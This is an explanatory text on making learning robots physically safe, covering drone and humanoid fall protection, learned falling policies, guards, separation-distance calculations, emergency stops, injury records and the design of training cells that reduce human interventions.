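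A soft frame can also make recovery easier for the controller. Hermeler and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Karydis at 3.5 metres per second, in which the same controller recovered in every trial with a compliant frame and in none with a rigid one. The drone in *HoLoArm* (Pham, Eschmann and colleagues, 2026) has a learned controller and flexible arms inspired by the joints in a dragonfly's wing. It survived collisions at up to 7.6 metres per second and recovered within 0.3 to 0.6 seconds.

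### Harnesses and pads for humanoids

If a 42 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 250 joules, a hundred times the kinetic energy of a 5 kg arm moving at 1 metre per second.

During training, researchers usually hang a humanoid from a fixed overhead frame. The harness has to hold much more than the robot's weight, because a robot that falls when its elastic rope is barely taut pulls on the rope with about twice its weight at the lowest point, which is more than 800 newtons for the 42 kg robot. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed frame restricts where the robot can go and often pulls it off balance, which slows learning.

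In one experiment, a robot arm replaced the frame that holds up a humanoid robot while it learns to walk. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 3.4 kg humanoid 56 centimetres tall. A force sensor lets the arm follow the robot horizontally while holding it up. The arm sinks by 2 centimetres over 50,000 training steps, until the robot carries almost all its own weight. If the robot tips too far or pulls hard to one side, the arm lifts it back to its starting position. After 20 minutes of practice on a treadmill, ToddlerBot walked twice as fast as it did with the policy it learned in simulation.

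Hu and colleagues note that industrial arms can lift up to 600 kg, so the method could work for full-size humanoids. However, an arm strong enough to catch one would itself be a serious hazard, and people would have to stay away from it during training.

Outside the laboratory there is no harness, so the robot has to withstand the fall. Wang and colleagues tested their impact-stiffening pads, described in the previous section, on their 42 kg humanoid. Without pads, it broke within three falls, with damage including cracked housings, broken circuit boards and jammed motors. With pads, it got up from more than 30 falls in a row without visible damage, and also survived tumbles down long staircases and a drop from three metres.

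Simulations of 1,300 falls caused by pushes, slips, obstacles and power failures guided the placement of the pads. The hardest blows landed on the sides of the body and on joints that stick out, which matched the damage on scrapped robots. In tests on the real robot, the pads reduced the area under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. They did not make the motors noticeably hotter during ten minutes of walking. The cameras and other sensors remain exposed because padding would block their view.

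Designers of smaller robots can also use sacrificial parts, which wear out or break in place of something more expensive. The Open Ant's socks and the hull of the 2017 drone are examples. Humanoids offer fewer opportunities for this. Shi, Lyu and Wang observe in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a person can hurt an arm to save the head and then heal, but a robot may be out of service until somebody repairs the joint.

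### Learning to fall

A walking policy acts to keep the robot upright, and this can make a fall worse. Shi and colleagues simulated pushes and joint failures on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The ordinary walking policy produced higher contact forces than a controller that held the robot in its starting pose.

They then trained a policy to reduce the damage. It learned to fold the arms into a triangle, which distributes the impact across several joints, and to spread the legs to lower the body. But when they directly rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, it learned to hit the ground with its arms straight, which would probably break a real robot's joints.

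*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used the G1. A separate neural network monitors the joint and balance sensors and switches control to a falling policy when a fall has become unavoidable, about 0.4 seconds before impact. Training penalized a newton of force on the head or hands a thousand times as heavily as one on the shins or shoulders. The trained policy moves the robot in ways a person could not move, such as turning the waist 180 degrees. In simulation, 0.7% of falls hit a protected part, compared with 99% when the walking policy stayed in control.

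In the same simulations, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons, 68% below the 4,036 newtons with the walking policy and 59% below the force in damping mode, a common setting in which the joints only resist motion. On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured impulse, which is force added up over time, and found it 22% lower than in damping mode. Spreading an impact over a longer time can greatly lower its peak force while hardly changing its impulse, so the reductions in force and impulse are not directly comparable. The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs, where some of the worst falls happen.

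A falling policy has to suit the particular robot, including anything it carries. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a 16.2 kg two-legged robot to fall softly into a pose that the user chooses. They based the penalties for hitting each part on earlier damage, most of which was to the head, shoulders and elbows. In one simulated experiment, they retrained the policy to treat a battery pack on the robot's back as especially fragile. The force on the pack that was exceeded in only the worst 5% of falls dropped from 3,322 newtons to 811. In the real tests, they repeatedly pushed one robot over with a stick, and it was not damaged.

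Researchers disagree about how much robots should copy people when learning to fall. Shi and colleagues argue that human falls are a poor fit for a rigid metal body. But Wang and colleagues found that training without human examples often failed to settle on a good fall, so they used recordings of people.

For fast stunts, *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an option between carrying on and falling, in which the robot abandons a flip and tries to land on its feet. The software estimates fifty times a second whether the current policy can avoid a fall. If it can't, the software switches to the landing policy, with a protective fall as the last resort. In simulated front flips with random disturbances, this cut the share of attempts in which a G1 hit its head from 27.7% to 1.6%, while its success rate fell only from 62.1% to 59.6%. On a real LimX Oli humanoid doing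 side flips, whichever policy was in control at the end achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials.

This arrangement is useful while a robot is still learning. Ju and colleagues tested it in simulation on 16 versions of a policy saved at different stages of training, and it protected the head at every stage. When they switch to a new main policy, they need to retrain only the network that predicts its falls.

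### What durability means for people nearby

A durable robot lets researchers take more risks. Gandhi and colleagues could not have collected 11,500 crashes with a drone that broke in every crash, and Meng and colleagues expect protective falling to encourage more aggressive experiments. Bystanders may therefore face more falls and faster collisions.

Some protective parts help both the robot and the people near it. A hull keeps fingers away from a drone's rotors, and pads soften a blow for both. Thicker metal helps only the robot, and Wang and colleagues point out that its extra weight requires still more reinforcement.

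An impact can still be dangerous after a large reduction in force. In Ju and colleagues' simulations of the LimX Oli, the typical peak force on parts other than the feet decreased from 4,561 newtons to 2,961 in attempts that ended in a fall. This is still nearly seven times the 440 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief impact on the thigh. A thigh is softer than the floor and would lower the force, but a person pinned underneath could not recoil to lower it further. Light robots can also hit too hard. By the two-mass formula, a rigid 371-gram drone flying at 5 metres per second would strike a free forearm with about 560 newtons, above the limit of 320. A soft frame would reduce this force, but counting successful recoveries does not measure the reduction.

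Shi and colleagues come closer to measuring the danger to others, because they also record the kinetic energy of each body part as it falls. Their policy produced the lowest energies of the methods they compared. But neither their policy nor Meng and colleagues' uses camera images, so neither can steer a fall away from a child. The spread legs and outstretched arms that protect the robot may also widen the area it hits. A falling humanoid can reach roughly its own height in any direction, and further with its arms extended, so people need to stand at least that far away.

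## Guards, monitored zones and emergency stops

A robot cannot hit someone who stays out of its reach, so engineers limit where the robot can go, keep people out of that space while it moves, and stop it when somebody enters. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for workplace inspectors, describes most of the usual devices for doing this. It follows US standards from 2012 and predates the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots.

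Guards, monitored zones and emergency stops suit learning robots because they don't require anyone to predict what the policy will do. Their weakness is that people sometimes have to enter the robot's workspace to free a jammed part or put an object back for the next attempt. Accident records suggest that many injuries happen during such work.

### Limiting where the robot can go

OSHA distinguishes several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and its load could reach. Limiting devices reduce this to the restricted space, and the operating space is the part the robot's program uses. An exploring policy may visit any part of the restricted space, so its designers can't count on a smaller operating space.

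The simplest limiting device is a mechanical stop, a block that a joint runs into at the end of its permitted range. It needs no power or sensors, but it has to withstand the hardest blow the arm can deliver. A half-metre arm with an effective mass of 5 kg at the tip and a tip speed of 2 metres per second carries 10 joules of kinetic energy. To absorb this, a rubber block 5 centimetres from the joint that compresses by 5 millimetres must exert an average force of 2,000 newtons, or more if the motor is still driving the joint. The tip travels another 5 centimetres as the block compresses.

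Mechanical stops limit each joint separately. They can prevent an arm from turning towards a doorway, but they can't keep the gripper out of a box-shaped region in the middle of the workspace, because many combinations of joint angles lead there. For that, designers use a safety-rated position limit, in which a controller calculates the arm's position from its joint sensors and stops the motors when the arm crosses a programmed boundary.

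The arm travels past the boundary before it stops. If it moves at 1 metre per second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the arm stops 25 centimetres past the boundary. OSHA counts this overrun as part of the restricted space, so the boundary has to be at least 25 centimetres inside the fence.

### Ordinary software and safety-rated limits

A speed limit can be a single line in the program that runs the policy. It is easy to add, but it fails if the program freezes, someone confuses metres with millimetres, or a researcher raises it for an experiment and forgets to change it back.

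A safety-rated limit runs on a separate controller whose settings the policy cannot change. Typically, two circuits measure the arm's speed independently, and either can stop the robot if it measures too high a speed or if the two measurements differ. The ISO 13849 standard grades such systems by how often they fail dangerously. Designers of industrial robots commonly aim for performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

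That figure covers faults in the safety system, but not the mistake of setting the limit too high. To check quickly for altered settings, OSHA suggests comparing the checksum, a short code calculated from all the safety settings, with the value from the last inspection. This is especially useful in a laboratory where several people reconfigure the same arm.

It makes sense to combine a safety-rated speed limit with an ordinary software limit set slightly lower. Exceeding the safety-rated limit usually stops the robot rather than slowing it down, so a policy that kept exceeding it would spend much of its training time at a standstill. With the lower limit in place, the policy rarely triggers the safety-rated one. The risk assessment should count only the safety-rated limit.

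### Fences, light curtains and scanners

A fence keeps people out and can also stop parts that fly out of the gripper. Its door usually has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the door opens. If the robot takes longer to stop than a person takes to reach it, a lock can hold the door shut until the robot has stopped.

Closing the door should not restart the robot, because somebody may still be inside. The usual solution is a reset button outside the fence, placed where the person pressing it can see the whole enclosure. In one of OSHA's examples of accidents, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

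Learned policies can make it more dangerous to restart a robot after a stop. Suppose a policy moves the gripper's target by up to 1 centimetre per command and sends ten commands a second. If the door interlock stops the motors but the policy keeps running, the target can be half a metre from the gripper after five seconds. When the motors come back on, the arm lunges towards it. The control software should pause the policy during a stop and set the target to the arm's actual position before restarting.

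A light curtain replaces part of the fence with a row of light beams, and the robot stops when something interrupts them. People can load parts without opening a door, but the curtain does not block flying objects. It also cannot detect someone who has walked through it and is standing inside. A laser scanner can cover the floor beyond the curtain by sweeping a beam across a horizontal plane, but a scanner at shin height may miss an arm reaching over that plane. Pressure-sensitive mats also detect people on the floor, and they can also miss reaching arms.

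*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed 77 severe robot accidents in the US from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, such as hands.

Guards can also fail because people go around them. In *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, Posch (2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it, and the arm crushed him. In the 1984 US case described earlier, the worker whom a robot pinned against a steel pole had crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. CDC (1985) concluded that the barrier was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental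 entry.

Some work requires a person to be inside the fence while the robot has power. OSHA describes a manual mode for this. In this mode, the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the person holds a three-position switch halfway down. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person might do either.

The slow speed gives the person time to move away, but it does not make every contact harmless. By the collision formula used earlier, a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg moving at 250 millimetres per second would press on a clamped forearm with a peak force of 194 newtons, which is above the 160 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained contact.

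### The protective separation distance

A light curtain is useful only if it is far enough from the robot. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that lets the robot stop before a person can reach it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, state it as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are:

- **S_h, the person's approach:** how far the person walks before the robot has stopped.
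- **S_r, the robot's travel while the system reacts:** how far the robot moves before it starts braking.
- **S_s, the stopping distance:** how far the robot moves while braking.
- **C, the allowance for reach:** how far a hand or arm can extend into the danger area before the sensor detects the person.
- **Z_d and Z_r, the allowances for measurement error:** how wrong the measured positions of the person and the robot could be.

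If the robot brakes steadily, it covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The three movement terms then add up to

v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + ½·v_r·t_s

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time and t_s is the stopping time. The table applies this to a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. In each case, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react.

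| | Robot at 1 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Robot at 0.25 m/s, stops in 0.1 s | Robot at 2 m/s, stops in 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.64 m | 0.32 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel while the system reacts | 0.10 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m | 0.60 m |
| **Total before allowances** | **0.89 m** | **0.36 m** | **1.92 m** |

In all three cases, the distance the person walks is the largest term. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it can stop sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. Bricher and Müller note that the assumed walking speed rises to 2 metres per second for distances below half a metre. At that speed, the slow robot needs 0.44 metres instead of 0.36.

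The allowances can be as large as the rest of the sum. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, allows 0.85 metres for the reach of an undetected arm. This would raise the total for the robot moving at 1 metre per second from 0.89 to 1.74 metres. A light curtain with closely spaced beams needs a much smaller allowance because it detects a hand almost immediately. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, the error in the robot's position is typically about 0.1 millimetres and can be ignored. The error in the person's position is larger, partly because laser scans are coarse.

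Engineers can often take a conventional robot's speed from its program, but for a learned policy they have to use the greatest speed the hardware permits, because a policy that has always moved the arm at 1 metre per second may still command 2. At the higher speed, the arm takes twice as long to stop if the brakes slow it at the same rate, and the distance before allowances grows from 0.89 to 1.92 metres. A fence or curtain placed for 1 metre per second would be more than a metre too close.

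A safety-rated speed limit can justify a smaller distance, but the policy may accelerate the arm past the limit before the system reacts. For example, if the arm is moving at a limit of 0.25 metres per second and can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it could reach 0.75 metres per second in the 0.1 seconds before braking begins. If it then brakes at the same rate as the slow robot in the table, the required distance is about 0.80 metres, more than twice the 0.36 metres in the table.

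The reaction time also has to be the worst-case value. Bricher and Müller measured it for several neural networks that find people in camera images. The robot's controller switched on a light bulb, and the researchers timed how long the robot then took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb came on just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. If this adds 0.2 seconds, a person walks another 32 centimetres.

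Bricher and Müller's system slows the robot according to which part of the body is nearest, and it shortened a screwdriving task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. It omits the stopping distance from the formula because the robot slows to a speed at which contact is allowed instead of stopping. They say that it is a feasibility study and not a certified safety system. A network that detects people can also make mistakes, and if one were used to protect people from a learned policy, both the robot's movement and the protection against it would depend on training data.

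### Emergency stops, protective stops and brakes

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a safeguard such as a door switch or light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically. Emergency stops are a backup because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button, and a collision is usually over by then. They can still free someone who is trapped, but only if people know how to use them. Posch reports that Urada's colleagues could not help him because they didn't know that opening the fence would turn off the robot.

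Electrical standards divide stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is off at once, and brakes and friction stop the robot | Works even if the motor controller is faulty | The arm may swing off its path |
| 1 | The motors slow the robot, then the power goes off | The arm can stay on its path | Needs a working motor controller until the robot stops |
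| 2 | The motors stop the robot and hold it still with the power on | The robot can restart quickly | A fault could set it moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. OSHA describes a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, for cases in which a person briefly enters a shared workspace. If the stationary robot moves, a separate monitor stops it immediately. Leaving the power on reduces wear on the switches, which helps when people interrupt a robot many times a day.

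Most industrial arms have brakes that close when the power fails. Springs press each brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the robot runs. If the motors lose power a tenth of a second before the brakes close, a freely falling load drops 5 centimetres and reaches 1 metre per second. A category 1 stop avoids this because the motors can hold the load until the brakes have closed. Category 0 stops at full speed also wear the brakes, and an exploring policy may trigger many. OSHA recommends regular tests of stopping performance, which would reveal worn brakes before the separation distance becomes too short.

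An arm can also stop when its contact force exceeds a cutoff, but the force keeps rising while the system reacts. A cutoff of 60 newtons, for example, is high enough to seat a plug that needs 40. If the arm presses on a trapped forearm at 0.25 metres per second and takes a hundredth of a second to react, it moves another 2.5 millimetres. With a forearm stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, this adds 100 newtons, so the force reaches the sustained limit of 160 before the arm begins to brake. A soft wrist with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre would reduce the increase to about 2.4 newtons, as long as its springs had not reached the end of their travel.

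Stopping a robot arm does not release a trapped hand. The brakes, or the motors in a category 2 stop, hold the arm in place and keep pressure on the hand. Some systems back the arm away slightly after a contact, but this requires power and free space behind the arm. Many industrial arms also have a control that releases the brakes so people can move the joints manually. Someone may need to support the arm first, because it can fall once the brakes are released.

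### When cutting the power is dangerous

An arm bolted to a bench can rest safely in nearly every pose if its brakes work, but the load it is holding may fall. If a vacuum gripper loses suction while holding a 5 kg part one metre above the floor, the part hits the floor with 49 joules of energy. A gripper held closed by springs keeps its grip without power, and a valve can keep a suction cup sealed for a while after the pump stops.

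Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. If a robot stops moving while pouring hot oil, the oil may keep flowing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define how a robot may end each action when it loses permission to continue, then withdraw permission at random moments and compare what the robot does with the approved plan. Random tests are particularly useful for a learned policy, which has no written list of steps to check. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after further training, because the robot might then be in a different position when the stop arrives.

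A two-legged robot usually stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power it collapses, and the fall of a 42 kg humanoid can release about 250 joules, as calculated earlier. The robot can still tip over if its joints are locked. If its centre of mass is 80 centimetres high and it leans 2 degrees past its balance point, the lean grows to 30 degrees in about a second.

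Designers therefore have to give the robot time to reach a stable position. It can finish its step and crouch or kneel before turning off its motors, like a category 1 stop that lasts several seconds. A safety-rated timer can cut the power if this takes too long, though the robot may then fall. Designers can also cut power to the arms while the legs keep balancing, so that the motors stop driving the arms without causing a fall. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of the problem, and a harness can catch a walking robot during training.

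A controlled stop is only as reliable as the software that keeps the robot upright. If a learned policy does the balancing, the stop depends on the same component whose mistakes it is meant to contain. A separate, thoroughly tested balance controller would be better, but it would have to take over from whatever posture the policy leaves the robot in, and from some postures no controller could prevent a fall.

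Slow stops also require more space. If a humanoid walks at 1 metre per second and needs one second to stop after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the separation formula gives 2.36 metres before allowances. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and might fall over at the end of the stop, people need to stay about 4 metres away. Few homes or workshops have that much room. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) nevertheless expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, although safety standards for them are not ready.

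### What injury records show

Robots killed at least 41 workers in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found these deaths by searching a national register for words such as "robot" and reading each description. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile ones for seven.

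At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance is recorded in 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards and in 8 of the 19 before that. The increase may partly reflect better records, since descriptions in the register could be much longer from 2011.

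Layne does not count how many victims were inside a guarded area. The descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain in about a quarter of the deaths, but a short description may omit a fence that was there. Maintenance on a stationary industrial robot usually means going inside its guards, so the true share is probably higher, though nobody can calculate it from these records.

Korean records show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but in abnormal jobs such as removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly. In 52% of all the accidents, the robot trapped or crushed part of the worker's body,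 and in 36% it collided with the worker.

Lee and colleagues name unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the accidents and want risk assessments to pay more attention to operators' psychology and personal traits. That may help, but focusing on behaviour can distract from design faults. If workers keep reaching into a machine to remove scrap, changing the machine so that scrap falls out of the enclosure by itself would be more reliable.

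Less severe injuries are more varied. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. The robot was caged in 150 cases and uncaged in 336, and the descriptions of the other 590 were unclear on this. The robot was switched on in 522 cases and off in 202.

Nobody knows how many workers used each kind of robot, so these numbers do not show that cages make work twice as safe. In claims involving a caged robot, the worker may also have been outside the cage. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting robot parts, and a guard would not prevent those.

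Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards and better robots contributed, which is plausible because robot use was growing. But they counted claims, not injuries per robot or per hour of work, so their data cannot separate the effect of the standards from other changes in Ohio's factories.

Most of these records concern conventionally programmed robots. Layne says most of the deaths seem to involve traditional industrial machines. None of the studies reports learning robots separately. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* adds that injuries from newer robots are poorly documented and that robot injuries have no standard classification codes. The records therefore cannot show whether learning robots injure people more often than conventional ones.

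Freeing a plug or resetting a scene during training is a concern because it closely resembles the fault-clearing in these accidents, and a learning robot may need it far more often than a finished production line. If a robot makes 500 attempts a day and needs help after one in ten, someone has to enter its enclosure 50 times a day. Each visit also tempts people to climb over the fence or leave the door switch taped down.

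### A learning agent that chooses the barriers

Designers usually choose guards by hand, using a risk assessment and their experience. In *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures*, Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose guards for one simulated workstation shared by a person and a robot. The agent designed the protection around the robot but did not control its arm.

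It could choose from three measures:

- **A physical barrier,** which it drew on the floor plan point by point.
- **A detection barrier,** such as a laser beam, which could be active for part of the robot's cycle.
- **A speed-monitored zone,** a box in which the robot had to keep its tool below a set speed. The simulation calculated this speed from the risk of injury.

After each choice, the simulation recalculated where people could walk, where the robot would end up after a safety stop, and the risk of collision or crushing for each part of the body. The reward favoured lower risk, especially a lower chance of any contact. It penalised measures that blocked people's access, slowed the robot's work or required large monitored zones. Novak and colleagues adjusted the weights of these goals by hand until the agent behaved as they wanted.

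The agent chose one physical barrier and one speed-monitored zone. The barrier stood to the right of the robot and protected passers-by from its wrist. The zone was active throughout the robot's movement and reduced the remaining risks to the operator and passers-by. The result is sensible, but the researchers present it only as a demonstration that the method can work. They acknowledge that for a single workstation it does much the same thing as ordinary optimisation. They aim to build an agent that can quickly suggest safety measures for workstations it has not seen before.

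The method would need a major change before it could protect people from a learning robot, because it calculates risk along a path known in advance. An exploring policy has no such path, so the simulation would have to cover every position and speed the robot's limits allow, which would probably lead the agent to choose more fences and lower speeds. The simulation also assumes that people cannot get past a physical barrier, so the agent's choices don't account for a worker who climbs over one.

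## Arranging the places where robots learn and work

A fence keeps people away from a robot until they have to go inside, for example to fetch a plug the arm has dropped behind the bench. A raised edge around the bench would keep the plug within the arm's reach, so nobody would need to enter. This applies inherently safe design to the room instead of the machine. The edge works whatever the policy commands, and the policy doesn't have to learn anything about the hazard.

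### The training cell

A training cell is the bench and enclosure where a robot practises, and its designer can choose almost everything in it. The designer can leave out glass, blades and liquids unless the task requires them, and can replace heavy or fragile objects with foam or plastic copies. A 50-gram foam block that flies out of the gripper at 2 metres per second carries 0.1 joules, while a 1-kilogram steel block at the same speed carries 2 joules.

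A tray with sloping sides returns a ball or a round peg to the middle. A cube slides back only if the tangent of the slope angle exceeds the coefficient of friction, so a coefficient of 0.3 requires a slope of about 17 degrees. A cord can hold an object instead, but it has to be shorter than the distance from its anchor to the edge of the bench, or the object can hang over the side. Cords also snag, as the Open Ant's cables did, so it helps to include a weak link that breaks before the cord pulls hard on the gripper.

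Lighting matters because a policy that relies on camera images may treat a shadow as a new situation. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built benches for testing policies on small robot arms around the clock, with a lamp over each bench to keep the light constant. They also set a boundary that the arm could not cross, to keep a poor policy from wrecking the scene.

Something also has to reset the scene between attempts. A spring that pulls a drawer shut needs no sensors or software, but it works only for that drawer. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate reset policy for each scene, using about 100 demonstrations that took less than two hours to record. A third option is to pair tasks that undo each other. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) taught a home-built arm to move a cube from a taped square to a tray and back again, so each success set up the next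 attempt.

### How often people still have to step in

Each manual reset brings a person's hands within the arm's reach, so the number of interventions is a rough measure of exposure. Several recent studies report this number.

In *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model planned each reset from a library of short learned skills, such as closing a drawer. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoided resets. After each attempt, an AI model looked at the resulting scene and picked a task that was possible in it, such as taking a mug off a stand if one is already hanging there. The table compares these systems with the two described above.

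| Study | Running time | Attempts | Interventions | Per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, manual resets | 1.5 h | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jiang and colleagues, automatic resets | 3.4 h | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Telrandhe and Sharma | 51 min | 79 | 11, including setting up | 14 |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 h | 456 | 30 | 6.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 24 h | About 850 | 3 | 0.4 |

Only Fang and colleagues' robot was learning during these runs. Over five runs, its average success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. The other studies tested or operated finished policies.

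The tasks also explain much of the difference. In Zhou and colleagues' 24-hour run, the robot opened and closed a drawer, which cannot roll off the bench, while Fang and colleagues' robot handled loose cubes and a mug. Of the 30 interventions Fang's robot needed, 21 were for an object that had landed in an awkward position, 7 were for objects that were hard to separate, and only 2 were for an object out of reach. A better tray would therefore have prevented few of them, though a mug with a weighted base that rights itself might have helped more. By contrast, under the one of Telrandhe and Sharma's two scheduling rules that required more help, people spent most of their time on cubes knocked out of reach.

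People still recover dropped or overturned objects, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve through practice.

Automatic resets can fail without anyone noticing. Jiang and colleagues' system restored the scene in 76% of episodes, and its check on whether a reset had worked was right 91% of the time. If the check passes a failed reset, the next attempt starts from a scene that may differ from those in the policy's training data. Each episode took 121 seconds, compared with 53 for manual resets. People entered the workspace less often, but the robot ran for longer, which makes a fence more useful.

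An unattended cell also has to stay safe while it waits for help. Zhou and colleagues' system messages an on-call operator when it cannot recover by itself, and they assume the operator takes half an hour to respond by day and eight hours at night. An overnight wait would be dangerous if the robot had left a pan on a lit burner rather than a plastic aubergine in the wrong place.

### Damage during unattended runs

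Counting human interventions can miss damage and wear. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts and found that motors had failed in many of them after hard contact with the scene. The software restarted the motors and repeated the attempt, so these failures did not usually require a person. In a longer test, the policy's success rate dropped after about eight hours, which the researchers blamed on overheating motors. They now rest the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Telrandhe and Sharma had to refit a wrist part after two of their five sessions.

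*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran eight two-armed stations without supervision. It limited the grippers' force so that a misaligned part would make the robot stall instead of breaking something. If an arm exceeded its motion limits, the attempt ended and an automatic reset began. AI coding agents wrote the resets with human feedback. The agents then improved the policies, but could not change the resets or limits while doing so. One task was to cut a zip tie with scissors, so the designers could not keep every sharp object out of the station.

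### Recovery rules from one demonstration

In their July 2026 study of plug insertion and other tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the human supervisor's corrections with geometric rules based on one recorded demonstration:

1. **Straying.** If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the recorded path, the software guides it back to within 5 millimetres. It skips the correction if this would take the gripper backwards along the path.
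2. **Getting stuck.** If the gripper advances less than 5 millimetres in 20 steps near the target object, the software moves it back to a safe point and replays the recorded approach.
3. **Switching off.** Once the policy succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the software stops correcting it.

Training with the rules took between 8 and 45 minutes across the six tasks. Learning to hang up a spoon took 35 minutes with the rules and 70 with a human-supervised method. For a USB plug, the human-supervised method was slightly faster, at 6 minutes instead of 8. Without the second rule, the first could steer the arm into positions where it nearly got stuck, and training then went worse than with no rules.

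The system still needed a person to label each attempt as a success or failure, although that person could stand outside a fence. It also needed the scene to stay uncluttered, because the recorded path avoids obstacles only where the demonstrator kept clear of them. If somebody later leaves a mug on that path, the first rule could guide the arm towards it. The arm can also keep pushing for 20 steps before the second rule responds, so the cell still needs a force limit.

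Resetting only the arm is easy to automate and can prevent many failures. Telrandhe and Sharma's policy for placing the cube worked by itself but failed all five times when it alternated with the other task. Each attempt began with the arm wherever the last one had left it, but all the demonstrations had begun from the same arm position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts solved the problem. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for learning with infrequent resets, found a similar effect. Returning the arm without moving the objects raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points. When the scene was reset one-eighth as often, the gain was 10 points.

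### Workplaces

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot installed without a fence on a working production line, where it inserted and soldered motor cables. The robot used learning only for the steps that varied and followed programmed motions for the predictable ones. A fixed seat held each motor, and a holder kept the cables in place. When a force sensor under the seat detected a stuck cable, the robot pulled back a few millimetres and tried again. In 5 hours and 10 minutes it produced 108 motors, and 322 of its 324 cable connections succeeded.

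Workers came to load parts or remove motors every 12 to 15 minutes, or 21 to 26 times during the run. A neural network used laser measurements to detect anything approaching, and the robot slowed down or stopped depending on the distance. At the normal pace of 159 seconds per motor, 108 motors would take about 4 hours and 46 minutes, so slowing and waiting probably added about 24 minutes. The researchers suggest adding an automatic cable feeder. Together with a conveyor for parts and finished motors, this would remove most of the visits, so workers' safety would depend less on a neural network detecting them.

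Mobile robots need a floor plan that separates their routes from people's. A robot-only area works best if people have no reason to enter it, so tools, exits and break rooms should be elsewhere.

One-way routes reduce the speed at which vehicles collide. Two robots travelling at 1 and 0.8 metres per second collide at a relative speed of 1.8 metres per second if they meet head-on, but at only 0.2 metres per second if they are travelling in the same direction. In the two-mass model, this reduces the peak force to a ninth.

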